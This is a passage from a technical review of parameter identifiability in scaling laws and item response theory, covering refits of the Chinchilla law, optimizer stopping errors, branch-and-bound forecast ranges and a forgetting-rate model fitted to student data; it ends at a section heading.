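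The error grows with the width of the grid and with the gap between the exponents:

| Loss surface | α | β | Tokens underestimated, sizes within 2× of optimum | Tokens underestimated, sizes within 16× of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Asymmetric | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.7% | 23% |

Real experiments usually have grids of about 4× to 8×, for which the approximation gives errors of only 1.3% to 2.9% on the Chinchilla surface. The asymmetric surface is more extreme than most, but researchers have reported exponent ratios of two or three, particularly for models that handle images or audio as well as text.

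### Sampling in the wrong place

Using a narrow grid to fix this problem makes the method more sensitive to another mistake, which is centering the grid too far from the best size. Researchers have to guess where to center it because they don't know the best size before running the experiment. Even when the U is symmetric, it is not exactly a parabola, so a parabola fitted mostly to one side of it puts the minimum in the wrong place.

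Czech and colleagues tested off-center grids on the symmetric surface, where the lopsidedness error is zero. When they centered every grid on three times the best token count, the slope stayed correct but the intercept was too high. The error was largest for the narrowest grid, and algebra gives an overestimate of about 4% for an extremely narrow one.

The fitted slope is also wrong if the guess gets worse as the budget grows. In another simulation, the grid was centered correctly at the smallest budget and drifted to three times the best token count at the largest. The vertex error then varies with the budget, which tilts the line. For an extremely narrow grid, the fitted slope would be about 0.504 instead of 0.500. The resulting error keeps growing beyond the data, and at 10^24 operations the line would overestimate the best token count by about 6%. On the asymmetric surface, Czech and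 colleagues found that drift could produce errors of up to 35%.

They also saw signs of poor centering in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model. To estimate what this might cost, they read the Llama 3 data points off Meta's published plot and fitted them both with Approach 2 and by estimating all five constants jointly. Approach 2 recommended about 60% more tokens. If the joint fit is right, following Approach 2 for the largest Llama 3 model would waste about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million), or 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

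This estimate is less certain than the simulation results, because nobody knows the true optimum for Llama 3 and the "waste" is only the difference between two fits. The waste also can't come mainly from the lopsided U, because it was only 0.2%, or $39,000, when Czech and colleagues simulated a Llama-like surface with a narrow grid and threefold drift. Most of the gap in the real data seems to come from where Meta's runs happened to fall, since the two methods gave nearly the same result after the researchers removed badly centered points and budgets whose curves had no clear minimum.

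Tests on noise-free data can show that a method is biased, but not how much its estimates vary when the data are noisy. In a separate test with realistic noise, equal exponents and perfect centering, Approach 2 had no bias, but its estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of those from a joint fit. More runs would reduce that variance but wouldn't remove a bias caused by the shape of the parabola.

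### How well can ability scores be recovered?

The ability-and-difficulty formulas from the first section belong to item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human tests. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the question (or item), and a is the slope, which IRT calls discrimination. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination.

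The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually rescale the recovered values to match the true ones before comparing them. This is legitimate, but it hides any error in the overall level or spread of the estimates. A high correlation after rescaling shows only that the procedure recovers the order and relative spacing of the true values.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*. They asked 17 language models to grade students' answers to science questions from two data sets, and fitted a version of the Rasch model in which each student answer was an item. They then treated the fitted values as true, simulated new patterns of correct and incorrect grading, and refitted the model ten times for each data set. The recovered abilities correlated with the true ones at 0.999 and 0.998.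 For difficulty, the correlations were 0.896 and 0.895, with a typical error of about 0.5, or nearly half the standard deviation of the difficulties.

The imbalance arises because each ability estimate uses a model's results for a large set of student answers, while each difficulty estimate uses only 17 right-or-wrong outcomes. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) ran simulations with 25 to 1,000 models or items, repeating each condition 100 times. The error in item parameters fell as one over the square root of the number of models, and the error in ability fell as one over the square root of the number of items. Halving the error in difficulty therefore takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again doesn't have the same effect, because it reduces the noise in that model's answers without adding an independent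 respondent.

Simulation can also show whether a method's standard errors are accurate, since they should match the actual scatter of its estimates across repetitions. In Takayama and Shimizu's study, they did. The study also started with 100 models for which the probability given to the correct answer was recorded, then added models with only right-or-wrong records. The item estimates at first got worse, because the new records were noisier but counted equally in the fit.

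These simulations drew abilities from a bell curve, but the abilities of language models on a real leaderboard often cluster. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, therefore took item parameters and ability distributions from six real benchmarks. They simulated 18,000 conditions under three IRT formulas and compared four estimation methods. The classical methods could be too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

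The choice of software can affect the fitted parameters even when the formula is right. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that py-irt, a widely available package, recovered item parameters from synthetic data substantially less well than the other methods and took much longer.

A recovery study can't show whether the estimates are reliable on real answers, so Cong and colleagues also refitted their model to separate halves of the real data. Abilities estimated from different halves of the student answers correlated at 0.996 and 0.994. Difficulties estimated from different halves of the 17 graders correlated at about 0.79. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which treats safe responses as correct answers, runs a related check by selecting the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one fit and measuring how much of that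 discrimination remains in a second. This is sensible because items at the top of a noisy ranking are often there partly by luck.

### A forgetting rate that did not measure forgetting

Good parameter recovery under one experimental design doesn't guarantee good recovery under another. Kostanian and Beklaryan's (2026) study of human learners, *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, shows that the difference can be large. It describes a student's mastery of each topic with an equation in which practice raises mastery and forgetting lowers it at a rate Λ. Other constants describe how strongly a student responds to practice and how much practicing one topic helps with another.

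For two topics, a suitable schedule provably determines every constant. The schedule must include a period of rest and a period in which the student practices each topic alone at varying intensity. During rest the student only forgets, so mastery decays exponentially and Λ follows directly. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 over ten days gives a rate of ln 2/10, or about 0.07 per day. The intensity must vary because, at a single intensity, a weak response to hard practice can't be distinguished from a strong response to gentle practice.

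On noise-free synthetic data with this kind of schedule, fitting recovered the true parameters to machine precision. But adding noise of 0.01 to mastery, which runs from 0 to 1, produced a relative error of 18%. Noise of 0.05 made the estimates useless, with errors more than thirty times the true values.

Kostanian and Beklaryan then fitted the model to the records of 25,000 students on Junyi, an online learning platform, covering 39 topics. The fitted forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty, measured by how often students answered incorrectly. This correlation alone does not show that students forget difficult topics faster or that the model detected such an effect.

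Several checks contradicted that reading. Shuffling the order of each student's answers, which destroys any evidence of forgetting, lowered the correlation in one run only from 0.845 to 0.829. An older model of learning produced a correlation of 0.795 with a parameter for careless slips. A single forgetting rate shared by all 39 topics predicted held-out answers as well as 39 separate rates.

The equation suggests what went wrong. Under steady practice, mastery settles at g/(g + Λ), where g is the strength of learning from practice. Raising Λ lowers the predicted success rate, so the fit can adjust Λ to match a topic's error rate even if the data contain no information about forgetting. The records contained some evidence of forgetting, since accuracy fell from about 75% after gaps of less than an hour to 59% after gaps of more than thirty days. But only 2.4% of the answers came after a gap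 of a day or more, and the rest outweighed them in the fit.

To confirm this, Kostanian and Beklaryan ran a recovery study on the real schedule. They kept the timing and topic of every exercise but replaced the students' answers with answers simulated with forgetting rates they had chosen.

| Answers | True forgetting rates | Correlation of fitted rates with difficulty | Range of fitted rates |
|---|---|---|---|
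| Real | Unknown | 0.83 | 0.031–0.085 |
| Simulated | 0.05 for every topic | 0.72 | 0.030–0.085 |
| Simulated | Varied, unrelated to difficulty | 0.69 | 0.029–0.085 |

Even when every topic had the same true rate, the fit returned rates that differed almost threefold and rose with difficulty. When the true rates varied, their correlation with the fitted rates was only 0.18. Most of the original finding therefore comes from the schedule and the equation. The study does not explain the gap between 0.72 and 0.83, so a small real effect is still possible.

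Kostanian and Beklaryan checked whether the shuffling test can detect genuine forgetting by running a positive control on synthetic data in which forgetting really occurs. Their first attempt was uninformative because forgetting hardly affected the simulated answers, and the fit failed with or without shuffling. They then chose settings in which forgetting had a visible effect. After allowing for difficulty, the correlation between the fitted and true forgetting rates was 0.40 in the original order and 0.03 after shuffling. The test can therefore detect forgetting, although these settings made answers depend more steeply on mastery than the Junyi data suggest.

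The same precaution applies to language models. A recovery study that spreads its simulated runs evenly over model size and amount of training data gives little evidence about whether parameters can be recovered from a laboratory's real runs if those runs all used the same ratio of tokens to weights.

### Recovery assumes the formula it tests

Most of these studies generate data from the same formula they then fit, so they show that the estimation procedure works if the formula is true, but they can't show that the formula is true.

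The floorless power law from the previous section gave an exponent of 0.138 when the true one was 0.300. If a researcher simulated new data from that fit, with the same noise, and fitted the same model to them, they would recover 0.138 with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The recovery study would look excellent even though the exponent was wrong.

Comparisons between methods can also favor the method whose formula generated the data. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated products that had each faced only some of the available tests, with a weak product tested only on easy items and the best one mostly on hard items. Ranking products by their average score gave a correlation with the true ranking as low as 0.809, while a two-parameter IRT fit stayed above 0.99. The simulation shows that averaging can fail even in such an orderly setting. It is weaker evidence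 for IRT, because Kang generated the results from the IRT formula. Kang acknowledges this and does not claim that real evaluations follow the formula.

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) extends item response theory (IRT) by using the length of a language model's written reasoning as extra evidence about its ability. In simulations with 50 items and 100 to 500 language models, the extended formula estimated ability more accurately than plain IRT. But the simulated data came from the extended formula, with a correlation of −0.8 between ability and speed, and the paper's theory implies that the advantage vanishes when that correlation is zero. A full model-recovery study would also generate data from plain IRT and test whether the simpler formula then does better.

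Real data can violate an assumption built into a simulation. In their simulations, Takayama and Shimizu assumed that a model's probability for the correct answer equals its chance of answering correctly. They also combined two real leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For the 22 models that appeared on both, the estimated abilities tended to be higher from right-or-wrong records than from probability records. Much of the difference probably comes from scoring. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 and picks the option it rates most probable, it gets full credit in a right-or-wrong record but only 0.6 in a probability record.

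One improvement is to simulate data from a different formula than the one being fitted. Kostanian and Beklaryan cite earlier work by Doroudi and Brunskill, who generated data from alternative accounts of how students learn and fitted a standard model of learning to them. The best-fitting parameters could contradict their intended meanings, even though the model was mathematically identifiable. Such a test shows how a parameter behaves when its formula is wrong, at least for the kinds of error the researcher thought to include.

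A stronger check is to train a real network on data with a known structure and then fit the behavioral model to the network's outputs. Researchers have done this with text from hidden Markov models (random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol from each). Training does not force the network to follow the behavioral model's formula, so the fit can fail in ways the researcher did not anticipate.

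In this case the researcher knows the structure of the training text, but linking that structure to a fitted parameter takes a further assumption. If 90% of the documents came from one process, a parameter called the network's "prior" for that process should be close to 0.9, provided the network learned the proportions. If the fitted value is 0.6, the cause could be either the formula or the training. The researcher can often tell which by using the known process to calculate the best possible prediction for each sequence. If the network's predictions are close to the best possible ones and the fitted prior is still 0.6, the formula is the more likely cause.

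## How much do the constants of the Chinchilla scaling law tell us?

Researchers have examined the constants of the Chinchilla scaling law more closely than those of any other behavioral model of language models. Several groups have refitted the law to the same training runs, and comparing their results shows which constants those runs determine.

### The 2022 fit

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) asked how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times the weights on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

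Hoffmann et al. estimated the best division of compute between model size and training data in three ways. Approach 1 finds the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Approach 2 fits the parabolas described in the previous section. Approach 3 fits all five constants of L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β jointly and derives the best division from them.

The derivation is short. At a fixed budget C ≈ 6ND, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in size would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in text, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for the best size gives

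N_best = G · (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

The allocation exponent a sets how quickly the best model size grows with the compute budget. If a is 0.5, model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate.

The three approaches gave values for a of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, trained with the same compute on 300 billion tokens. This was good evidence for training smaller models on more text, but it did not test the five constants. Approach 3 had recommended a model with 40 billion weights for that compute budget.

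Most of the mismatch turned out to come from a software setting. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a different, plausible explanation. The best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high budgets than a power law allows, and the Huber loss gave little weight to the low-budget runs, which the formula fitted worst.

They also wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor.

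### An optimizer that stopped too soon

The DeepMind team did not release its losses as a table, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered data for 245 runs from a published scatter plot. They read model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its color. The color scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. Five models trained on very little text for their size had unusually high losses, and the researchers left them out of their main fit.

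| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 refit, 240 runs (standard error) | 2024 refit, all 245 runs (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

The 2022 values in the table come from comments in the source file of the original paper. The paper printed β as 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, D^0.28 is smaller than D^0.2849 by a factor of about 1.13, so this rounding alone makes the data term 13% too large and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. Using the rounded constants also changes the recommended model at Gopher's budget from 40 billion weights and 59 tokens per weight to 32 billion weights and 93 tokens per weight.

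Restoring the missing digits did not fully repair the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues treated the Huber loss as a description of the noise, estimated the noise level from the data, and calculated a log-likelihood for each set of constants. It was 562 for the rounded constants, 838 for the precise 2022 constants and 880 for the new ones. The difference of 42 between the last two is far too large to be chance, since the 95% cut-off for five constants together is about 5.5.

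One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed the cause. The fitting program had minimized the average of the Huber losses over the runs instead of their sum. Averaging leaves the minimum in the same place but makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller. A run whose loss is off by 0.5% contributes only about 0.0000045 even to the sum. Optimizers typically stop when further improvement looks negligible, and this one stopped before it reached the best constants.

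With the corrected constants, the formula gives an optimum of about 72 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens at Gopher's compute budget, close to what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Approach 3 therefore agrees with the other two, and the curvature that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed is no longer needed to explain the earlier gap between them.

### Two explanations for one narrow interval

The same fault affected the reported uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to random samples of the runs, in this case 100 samples each containing 80% of the data, and measuring how much the results vary. They reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. The precise 2022 constants give a = 0.4565, which is outside that interval.

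Besiroglu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples, let the optimizer finish each time, and got a standard error of 0.018 for a. That implies an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the reported width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so getting an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 2,500 (50²) times the 240 runs they had, or 600,000, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

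Reading losses from colors could have made the new interval too wide. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked this with a different figure from the 2022 paper, one that plots loss on an ordinary axis. Their program read the coordinates of 115 runs directly from the PDF's drawing instructions. Refitting the formula with DeepMind's resampling procedure gave an interval about 0.045 wide, centered near 0.50, so imprecise color reading does not explain the width.

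Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval. They used a shortcut known as a warm start, beginning each search from the constants already fitted to the full data instead of fitting each sample independently.

This is compatible with the early-stopping explanation, and the two faults probably narrow the interval in the same way. If the optimizer runs to completion, a warm start should do little harm, because the search will usually leave its starting point and find the best constants for the new sample. But if the search starts at the same point every time and stops almost immediately, the interval becomes very narrow. Early stopping can also produce a narrow interval without a warm start, since every sample uses the same grid of starting guesses and the search barely moves from them.

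Early stopping is better supported as the historical cause. A member of the original team confirmed it, and it also explains why the 2022 constants were wrong, whereas warm-starting the samples could affect only the interval.

### Why A and B are so uncertain

B rose from 411 in the 2022 fit to 2,085 in Besiroglu and colleagues' main refit, and to 12,530 when they included the five unusual runs. They found that the change from 411 to 2,085 was not statistically significant, while the much smaller changes in E and β were highly significant.

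A and B are hard to estimate accurately because they describe points far outside the data. A is the value of the size term at N = 1, a language model with a single weight, and B is the value of the data term after training on a single token. The smallest models in the study had tens of millions of weights. A small error in an exponent becomes a large error when the curve is extended that far. If the data term is known at 20 billion tokens, an error of 0.02 in β changes B by a factor of (2 × 10^10)^0.02, or about 1.6, which accounts for practically all of the 62% standard error on B.

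Comparing the terms at realistic scales gives a different picture.

| Quantity implied by the constants | 2022 fit | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size term at 1 billion weights | 0.360 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Data term at 1 billion tokens | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Data term at 20 billion tokens | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| E plus data term at 20 billion tokens | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
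| Loss at 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss at 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |

Although B varies thirtyfold, the data term at a billion tokens varies by only about 6%. The size term at a billion weights is almost the same in all three fits. At 20 billion tokens the data terms differ considerably, but differences in E offset this, so the sum of E and the data term is the same to two decimal places. The three-run example showed the same trade-off between a floor and a decaying term. The trade-off has little effect in the middle of the data, but it makes the predicted losses differ by 0.09 at Chinchilla's own scale.

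### Numerical trouble and statistical ambiguity

The awkward reference points also make the formula hard to fit. Czech and colleagues tested this on noise-free losses from a hypothetical law with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155. They calculated the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the squared error curves in each direction around the best fit. For noise-free data, it is proportional to the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvalues ranged from about 8 × 10^−6 to 3 × 10^6, nearly 12 orders of magnitude. The two flattest directions were almost entirely along A and B.

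Much of such a range in curvature comes from the parameters' units. In the refitted Chinchilla law, adding 1 to A changes the predicted loss of a billion-weight model by about 0.0007. The loss changes about 10,000 times faster with α, at a rate of about 7.4 per unit. Curvature depends on the square of this sensitivity, so the units alone account for a factor of about 100 million.

An optimizer can make progress in the steep directions and meet its stopping rule while A and B are still far from their best values. This problem has two good remedies.

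The simpler approach is to measure sizes and token counts relative to a point inside the data, or to the smallest run. If N₀ is a reference size, then A/N^α equals A₀ · (N/N₀)^(−α), where A₀ = A/N₀^α. The curve is unchanged, but A₀ is the size term for a model with N₀ parameters, which someone could train. When Czech and colleagues counted weights in millions and tokens in billions, their fits to 217 of the Chinchilla runs gave about 4.0 for A and 1.05 for B.

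The other remedy relies on the formula being linear in E, A and B once α and β are fixed. The program searches only over α and β. For each pair it tries, it calculates N^(−α) and D^(−β) for every run and finds the best E, A and B by ordinary linear regression. This method, called variable projection, reduced the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11. On noise-free data it recovered all five constants to within about a ten-millionth of a percent. A and B were therefore structurally identifiable, even though the error surface was nearly flat in their directions.

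The choice of fitting procedure matters more when the data are noisy. In simulations with few budgets and badly centered model sizes, a joint fit from a single random starting point missed the allocation exponent by as much as 296%. A grid of starting points, combined with the Chinchilla procedure's use of logarithms, reduced the worst error to 44%, and variable projection reduced it to 34%.

Both remedies make the minimum easier to find, but neither adds information about the constants, because every curve still fits the data equally well as before. The three-run example already measured scale relative to the smallest run, and its floor could still lie anywhere from 1.12 to 2.02. Variable projection finds one E for each pair of exponents, so if several pairs fit about equally well, several values of E remain possible. The remaining errors of up to 34% come partly from this ambiguity.

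### How different can nearly equal fits be?

An ordinary optimizer returns one set of constants but doesn't show how close their error is to the lowest possible, or which other sets would fit equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei address both problems with branch and bound, which eliminates whole regions of parameter values at a time.

They first rewrite the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predictions. For one measure of scale, it becomes

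L = E + T · r^u

where T is the size of the decaying term at the smallest run, r = e^(−α), and u is the natural logarithm of a run's scale relative to the smallest. A region, or box, is a range for each constant. Setting all the constants to their lowest values gives the lowest prediction anywhere in the box, and setting them all to their highest values gives the highest.

In the three-run example, the run at x = 10 had a loss of 2.702. One box contains the settings with E between 1.9 and 2.1, T between 2.0 and 2.2, and α between 0.2 and 0.3. The lowest prediction for that run within the box is 1.9 + 2.0 × 10^(−0.3), or 2.90, so every setting in it misses the measured loss by at least 0.20. If the program has already found a setting that is off by less than 0.01 on all three runs, it can discard the whole box.

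The sum of these unavoidable misses over all runs is a lower bound on the error of any setting in the box. If a box might still contain a better fit, the program cuts it in half and repeats the calculation on each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best setting found by more than a chosen tolerance. A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all settings whose error is below a chosen limit.

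The 74.6-fold disagreement about compute in the first section comes from a synthetic test of this method. The test used ten simulated losses, with 2% noise, at training budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 operations. Both fits used a three-constant law. Their errors differed by less than 0.12%, and the search proved that the better fit was within 0.02% of the optimum. Across all fits within about 1% of the optimum, the predicted loss at 300 times the largest training budget ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

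Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data to be ambiguous, and the fitted law also had the wrong form for these data. The true curve was a power law whose exponent changed from 0.474 to 0.331 partway through the range, with no floor. Extending it to the target scale gives a loss of about 0.045, well below every near-optimal forecast. A near-optimal set, like a likelihood profile, does not account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

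For real data, they used 123 Chinchilla runs, 133 Llama 3 runs, and two other collections of 149 and 81 runs. They fitted the five-constant law to each collection from 3,125 starting points, close to the usual Chinchilla procedure. They then looked for other values of the constants that fitted at least as well as those the procedure returned. At 300 times the largest training budget, these values implied compute requirements that differed by a factor of 14 in one collection and by up to 146 in others.

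These ranges can't be compared with the synthetic result, because the returned fits were often far from optimal. Branch and bound showed that their errors were between 2% and 180% above the minimum. When the fit is 180% above the minimum, the search accepts any setting with up to 2.8 times the lowest possible error, including many that a better optimizer would have ruled out. Trying more starting points usually narrowed the range, though on Llama 3 a grid of 32 starting points happened to find a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

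Mlodozeniec and Frei's version of the usual procedure may have repeated part of the 2022 mistake, since it also averages the Huber losses and uses the optimizer's default stopping rule. They did not test whether this caused the poor fits, but one could easily check this by summing the losses or tightening the stopping rule.

The proofs for real data cover only the minimum error. Proving the range of forecasts for a five-constant law at a tight tolerance required more computing than the researchers had available, so they found the ranges of 14 to 146 with an ordinary local search. Such a search can miss extreme settings, so the ranges may be too narrow for the tolerance used, even though that tolerance was often too generous.

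### Which tolerance is justified?

How far a setting's error can justifiably exceed the minimum depends on the number of runs, n. If the fit minimizes squared error, the noise is independent and normally distributed, and the noise level is estimated from the fit, then a forecast's 95% interval includes the forecasts from every setting whose total squared error is at most e^(3.84/n) times the minimum. This is the log-likelihood cut-off of 1.92 expressed as a ratio of errors.

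| Number of runs | Justified rise in squared error | Justified rise in absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 21% |
| 81 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 123 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 149 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 240 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The last column is the better guide to the Chinchilla procedure, which uses a Huber loss. This loss switches from squared to absolute error when a prediction is off by more than 0.1%, as most are. Absolute error corresponds to a noise model with heavier tails than a normal distribution, which changes the cut-off to e^(1.92/n). Both columns rely on an approximation that is poor for as few as ten runs, where the proper tolerance is probably even larger.

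By this standard, a 1% tolerance was too strict for the ten-run synthetic example, so the statistically acceptable forecasts would vary more than the reported ones. For the real collections, the justified tolerance is roughly 1% to 5%. A fit 2% above the minimum is therefore about as good as the best one, but a fit 180% above it is clearly inadequate. The range of forecasts at the justified tolerance is still unknown for these collections. Running the same local search with a different limit could estimate it without any proof.

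All of this assumes that the formula is right and that its errors are random noise. In the synthetic example, the lowest error implies that the curve missed the ten points by about 6% on average, although the added noise was only 2%. A researcher who knew the noise level from repeated runs would have rejected the formula, but most scaling studies train each model only once, so this check is rarely possible. Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge that their method doesn't model run-to-run variation.

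### What each constant is worth

E is between about 1.8 and 1.9 for the Chinchilla runs. The standard error of 0.03 understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the researcher's choices, such as which runs to include and which loss function to use for the fit. Including the five unusual runs raised E from 1.82 to 1.89. In fits to 217 runs, Czech and colleagues got 1.83 with a Huber loss and 1.91 with squared error.

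The claim that E measures the entropy of natural text has much weaker support. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that this entropy has no intrinsic definition, since no known process generates natural language with fixed probabilities. When they trained two-layer models with a context of only 100 tokens, the same formula gave a floor of 2.80. Differences in text and tokenization may account for part of the gap from Chinchilla's value. But a floor fitted to one family of models includes the loss from any patterns that family cannot learn at any size, so E is best read as the loss that one training recipe appears to approach.

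A and B have little meaning on their own. In the two-layer fit, B was 20,094, more than nine times the 2,144 that Barkeshli and colleagues got for Chinchilla. But the data term at a billion tokens was smaller, at 0.60 compared with 1.06 for Chinchilla, because β was also higher, at 0.503. The larger B therefore doesn't show that the small models suffered far more from limited data. Liu and Gore propose that researchers study the coefficients because they determine the best model shape and division of compute. Comparing coefficients for this purpose requires stating them at a common, realistic scale.

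The refits agree best on α. With one way of counting weights, it stays between about 0.32 and 0.35 across data selections and error measures. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published sizes of the Chinchilla models differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes that a standard formula gives for the models' published dimensions. They refit the law with each set of sizes, and with a third that nearly reproduced the published ones, and none of the five constants changed meaningfully.

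They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed A but not α, as the algebra predicts. Adding the same number of weights to every size, or subtracting it, did more harm. With changes of up to 40 million weights, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.57 to 1.90, while B and β barely moved. Adding 40 million weights nearly doubles the smallest model but hardly affects the largest, so the same fall in loss happens over fewer doublings of size, which raises α.

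The largest of these distortions are extreme for the Chinchilla models, but ordinary choices about which parameters to count can have a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an analysis by Pearce and Song in which including the embedding weights, which represent the individual tokens, raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. Values of α can therefore be compared only when it is clear how the parameters were counted for each.

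β is less certain. Its estimates run from 0.37 without the unusual runs to 0.45 with them, and from 0.41 to 0.46 across the error measures that Czech and colleagues tried. There is also evidence that no single β is right. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve of loss against text for each model size, and most of the exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6. The average squared error was about a sixth of that of the joint formula. More constants always allow a closer fit, so this comparison alone proves little. But a small neural network and another flexible method also predicted randomly held-out runs with about half the squared error of the joint formula, which suggests that the formula is misspecified.

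These problems affect the allocation exponent a less than they affect β. Besiroglu and colleagues' main refit gives 0.513, and Sun and Xiao's gives about 0.50. The neural network of Barkeshli and colleagues, which does not assume the Chinchilla formula, gives 0.48. Fits with a higher β give higher values of a. The exponents fitted to all 245 runs imply 0.567, although Besiroglu and colleagues' table lists 0.512 for that fit, and Czech and colleagues got 0.557 to 0.567. For these runs, a is roughly 0.48 to 0.57, so a thousandfold increase in compute calls for a model about 28 to 51 times larger.

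The exponent for how the best model size grows with compute varies with the training recipe. Czech and colleagues list DeepSeek's estimates of 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578 for three datasets, so scaling model size and training text equally is a reasonable default rather than a law.

Forecasts for much larger budgets are therefore imprecise. At 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight. But moderate mistakes in dividing compute between model size and training data have fairly little effect, because loss changes slowly around the best division. Under the corrected constants, training a 40-billion-weight model at Gopher's budget, as the flawed 2022 fit recommended, would have raised the loss by only about 0.003, equivalent to wasting about 11% of the compute.

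## Does accurate prediction show that a parameter is real?

When several sets of constants fit the same runs about equally well, the obvious next step is to test the formula on data not used in the fit. How much researchers can learn about any one constant from this test depends mostly on which data they hold out.

### Four kinds of held-out data

The easiest test is to hold back runs at random. If a laboratory has trained 240 models and holds back 40 of them, nearly every held-back run has fitted runs on both sides. Loss changes smoothly with scale, so almost any curve that passes close to the neighbors also passes close to the held-back run. In the three-run example, a held-back run inside the fitted range would barely help distinguish a floor of 1.1 from one of 2.1.

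Random splits also miss errors that all the points share. If a flaw in the evaluation text raises every loss by 0.1, it raises the hidden losses too. The fitted floor is then 0.1 too high, but the predictions match the hidden losses as well as before. Random splits do catch overfitting. A sensible control predicts each hidden point by interpolating between its nearest neighbors. If that works as well as the formula, the test does not support the formula.

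A harder test holds out a whole condition, such as every run of one size or every model from one family. This keeps near-duplicates of the held-out runs out of the fitting data, but predicting a condition in the middle of the range still requires only interpolation.

Holding out all data beyond a certain scale is an even harder test, because curves that agree inside the fitted range can diverge outside it, as they did in the three-run example. One such test is predicting the rest of an in-context learning curve from its first few examples.

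In the most demanding test, the researcher calculates what a parameter should be from a different kind of measurement, without looking at the curve, and then compares the result with the fitted value.

### A penalty in place of new data

Researchers with only a handful of points may not want to hold any back. An information criterion offers a substitute, because it estimates from the fitted data alone how well a formula would predict fresh data of the same kind. For small samples the usual choice is the corrected Akaike information criterion:

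AICc = −2 ln L̂ + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

L̂ is the likelihood at the best fit, k is the number of fitted constants and n is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. An extra constant can only improve the best fit, so the other two terms add a penalty for it, which is larger when data are scarce. With eight points, the penalty is 6.4 for two constants and 12 for three, so the third constant has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 2.8 to offset its added penalty. With 240 points, a rise of about 1.0 is enough.

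AICc approximates a test on new data at the same scales, so it is more like testing on a random split than testing extrapolation. It also ranks only the formulas the researcher thought to compare, and the best of them may still be poor.

### Five criteria fixed in advance

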